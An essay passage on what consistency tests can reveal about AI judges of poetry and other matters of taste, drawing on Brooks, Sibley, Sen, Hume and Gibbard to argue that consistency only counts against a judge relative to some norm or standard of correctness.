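In "The Heresy of Paraphrase", a chapter of *The Well Wrought Urn* (1947), the literary critic Cleanth Brooks argued that a poem's meaning lies in how its rhythm, images and tone work together and pull against one another. A paraphrase can help a reader find that meaning, but can't replace the poem. The heresy is the belief that a poem makes a statement that other words could make equally well, with the metre and imagery added as decoration.

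One of the poems Brooks discusses, John Donne's "The Canonization", begins "For God's sake hold your tongue, and let me love". "Please be quiet and allow me to love" makes the same request but loses the exasperation, the oath and the rhythm. A judge who gave both lines the same mark would pass an invariance test but miss what makes Donne's line good.

For poetry, then, rewording is a better test of a judge's sensitivity than of its consistency. If a tester replaces the lines of a fine poem with flat prose, the mark should fall. This is a soft check, because plain prose may improve a bad poem, so somebody must decide beforehand that the poem is fine. Brooks's point does not justify a change of verdict when a tester rewords only the instructions.

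If Frank Sibley was right in "Aesthetic Concepts" (1959), a tester cannot avoid the problem by listing the features that matter to an aesthetic quality. He argued that even a full description of a drawing's colours, lines and shapes never guarantees that the drawing is graceful or delicate. Pale colours and thin lines may make one drawing delicate and another feeble. Yet a drawing's delicacy depends entirely on features like these, so a small change to a single line can destroy it.

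Sibley's argument makes two kinds of check less reliable. An invariance check needs a change that makes no difference, but in a poem a comma or a line break might matter. A check on improvements needs a change that makes the work better, but a vivid image that improves one poem may overload another. Testers can still use such changes as soft checks if good readers agree about their effect on a particular work, but they can't assume the effect will be the same in another work.

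However, Sibley accepted that plain features can rule some descriptions out. A painting entirely in pale pastels can't be garish, so an AI judge that called it garish would be wrong, whatever anyone thought of the painting's merits. Testers therefore have a few firm checks even in matters of taste.

### Consistent by what standard?

A tester needs some idea of what a judge should be responding to before deciding whether a reversed preference, or a changed verdict on a reworded poem, counts against the judge. Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, argues that choices are consistent or inconsistent only in relation to something outside them, such as an aim, a value or a norm.

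In Sen's best-known example, a dinner guest takes an apple from a bowl of two but takes nothing when the bowl holds only one. Economists often assume that removing an option nobody chose shouldn't change the choice, but here removing the apple the guest would have left changes the choice from an apple to nothing. The guest may think it rude to take the last apple, but someone who saw only the choices couldn't tell whether the guest was being polite or was confused.

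An AI judge's preference between two poems may change when a third joins the list. The third poem should make no difference if the judge's task is to choose the better poem, but the change may be right if the task is to choose the poem that would add most to an anthology containing the others. A developer can't say whether the change is a fault without first deciding which task the judge has.

Bossert and Suzumura (2008), in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, respond to Sen by including the norm in the definition of rational choice. A chooser is consistent, given a norm, if each choice is the best option the norm permits. The norm against taking the last apple permits the guest to take nothing when there is one apple, and either nothing or an apple when there are two. Taking nothing in the first case and an apple in the second both fit a single preference for apples. We can then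 test for consistency again, but only after somebody has specified the norm.

If people could appeal to any norm they liked, they could excuse any inconsistency. Gustafsson discusses someone who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. These preferences look like a cycle, but "staying at home" may be two different options, because it is cowardly when the alternative is mountaineering and not when the alternative is Rome. If people could always divide options like this, no set of choices would be inconsistent. Gustafsson allows the division only where it is rational to care about the difference. Deciding where it is rational requires a judgment about what matters, which supports Sen's point.

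### Three views of a correct verdict

How much we can learn about a judge from its consistency also depends on what, if anything, makes its verdicts correct. If there are facts about value that hold whatever anyone thinks, a judgment about a poem can be right or wrong in the way a judgment about a chess position can. The arguments about cycles and parity are then about which rules hold for those facts. But a judge that ranked all poems in the reverse of their true order could still pass the transitivity, repeat and swap tests. To discover the mistake, someone would need another way to learn about value, and philosophers who believe in such facts disagree about what that could be.

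David Hume offered a different standard in "Of the Standard of Taste" (1757). He held that beauty depends on how people respond to things and is not a quality in the things themselves, but that some people respond better than others. Good critics have sound sense and a delicate taste, have practised and made many comparisons, and are free from prejudice. Hume took the joint verdict of such critics to be the true standard of taste.

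Hume illustrated delicacy of taste with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two of Sancho Panza's relatives were asked for their opinion of a cask of wine. One said it was good apart from a slight taste of leather. The other also praised it but noticed a slight taste of iron. People laughed at both until somebody emptied the cask and found an old key on a leather strap at the bottom.

The two men gave different reports, so a test of agreement would have counted against them. Both were right, and each had missed something the other noticed. The key vindicated them by providing evidence from outside their verdicts. It proved only that they could detect leather and iron, not that the wine was good. On Hume's account, however, that kind of discernment is part of what makes someone's opinion of a wine worth having.

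On this view, consistency checks are useful because they test whether a judge is qualified. A critic whose opinion of a poem depends on the order of the pages, or on whether the poet is famous, is not free from prejudice. A critic who scores the same wine differently at every tasting, as many of the wine judges in California did, lacks a delicate taste or enough practice. Passing the checks would not be enough to qualify a judge, since a critic could be perfectly consistent and have no feeling for poetry.

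Hume also accepted that good critics can differ without either being at fault, because temperaments vary between people and change with age. A reader may love Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty without having made an error. Even if each ideal critic had a transitive ranking, majority voting among them could still produce a cycle, as it can on any panel. It would then be fair to require transitivity of each critic but not of the standard they jointly set.

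On the third view, value depends on the judge's own attitudes. A poem is good for someone if they would still approve of it when fully informed and after careful reflection, and if that approval fits with everything else they care about. Correctness may then consist mostly of coherence. If a reader condemns sentimentality in one poem and praises it in another, and can find no difference that matters to them, the two verdicts can't both be correct. But no fact beyond the reader's own attitudes determines which one to give up. The reader could resolve the conflict either by learning to enjoy sentimental poems or by ceasing to enjoy any of them.

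On this view, passing many varied checks would count for more than it does on the other two. But the checks would still have to test the judge's deeper commitments, because stable verdicts on a hundred pairs of poems show little if the judge would abandon its criteria after brief reflection.

The verdicts of a coherent judge of this kind need not be correct for anyone else. If one reader cares most about originality and another about clarity, they may rank the same poems in opposite orders without either being inconsistent. Each ranking is correct for the reader who holds it, and neither reader has a reason to adopt the other's. The philosopher Allan Gibbard imagines an extreme case, a perfectly coherent Caligula who aims to make other people suffer as much as possible. His verdicts would pass consistency checks, but his victims would have no reason to accept them.

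With an AI judge, it is also unclear whose attitudes the verdicts should fit. A language model may have none of its own. Zhou and Ackerman found that models worked no harder for outcomes they consistently chose over others. If a model has no attitudes, the coherence of its verdicts can't make them correct in the way a reader's reflection might. If it has attitudes, its verdicts may be correct for the model but wrong for the student whose essay it marks. In either case, an editor who wants to know whether the judge represents the anthology's readers has to compare its verdicts with what those readers value, and they may not all value the same things.
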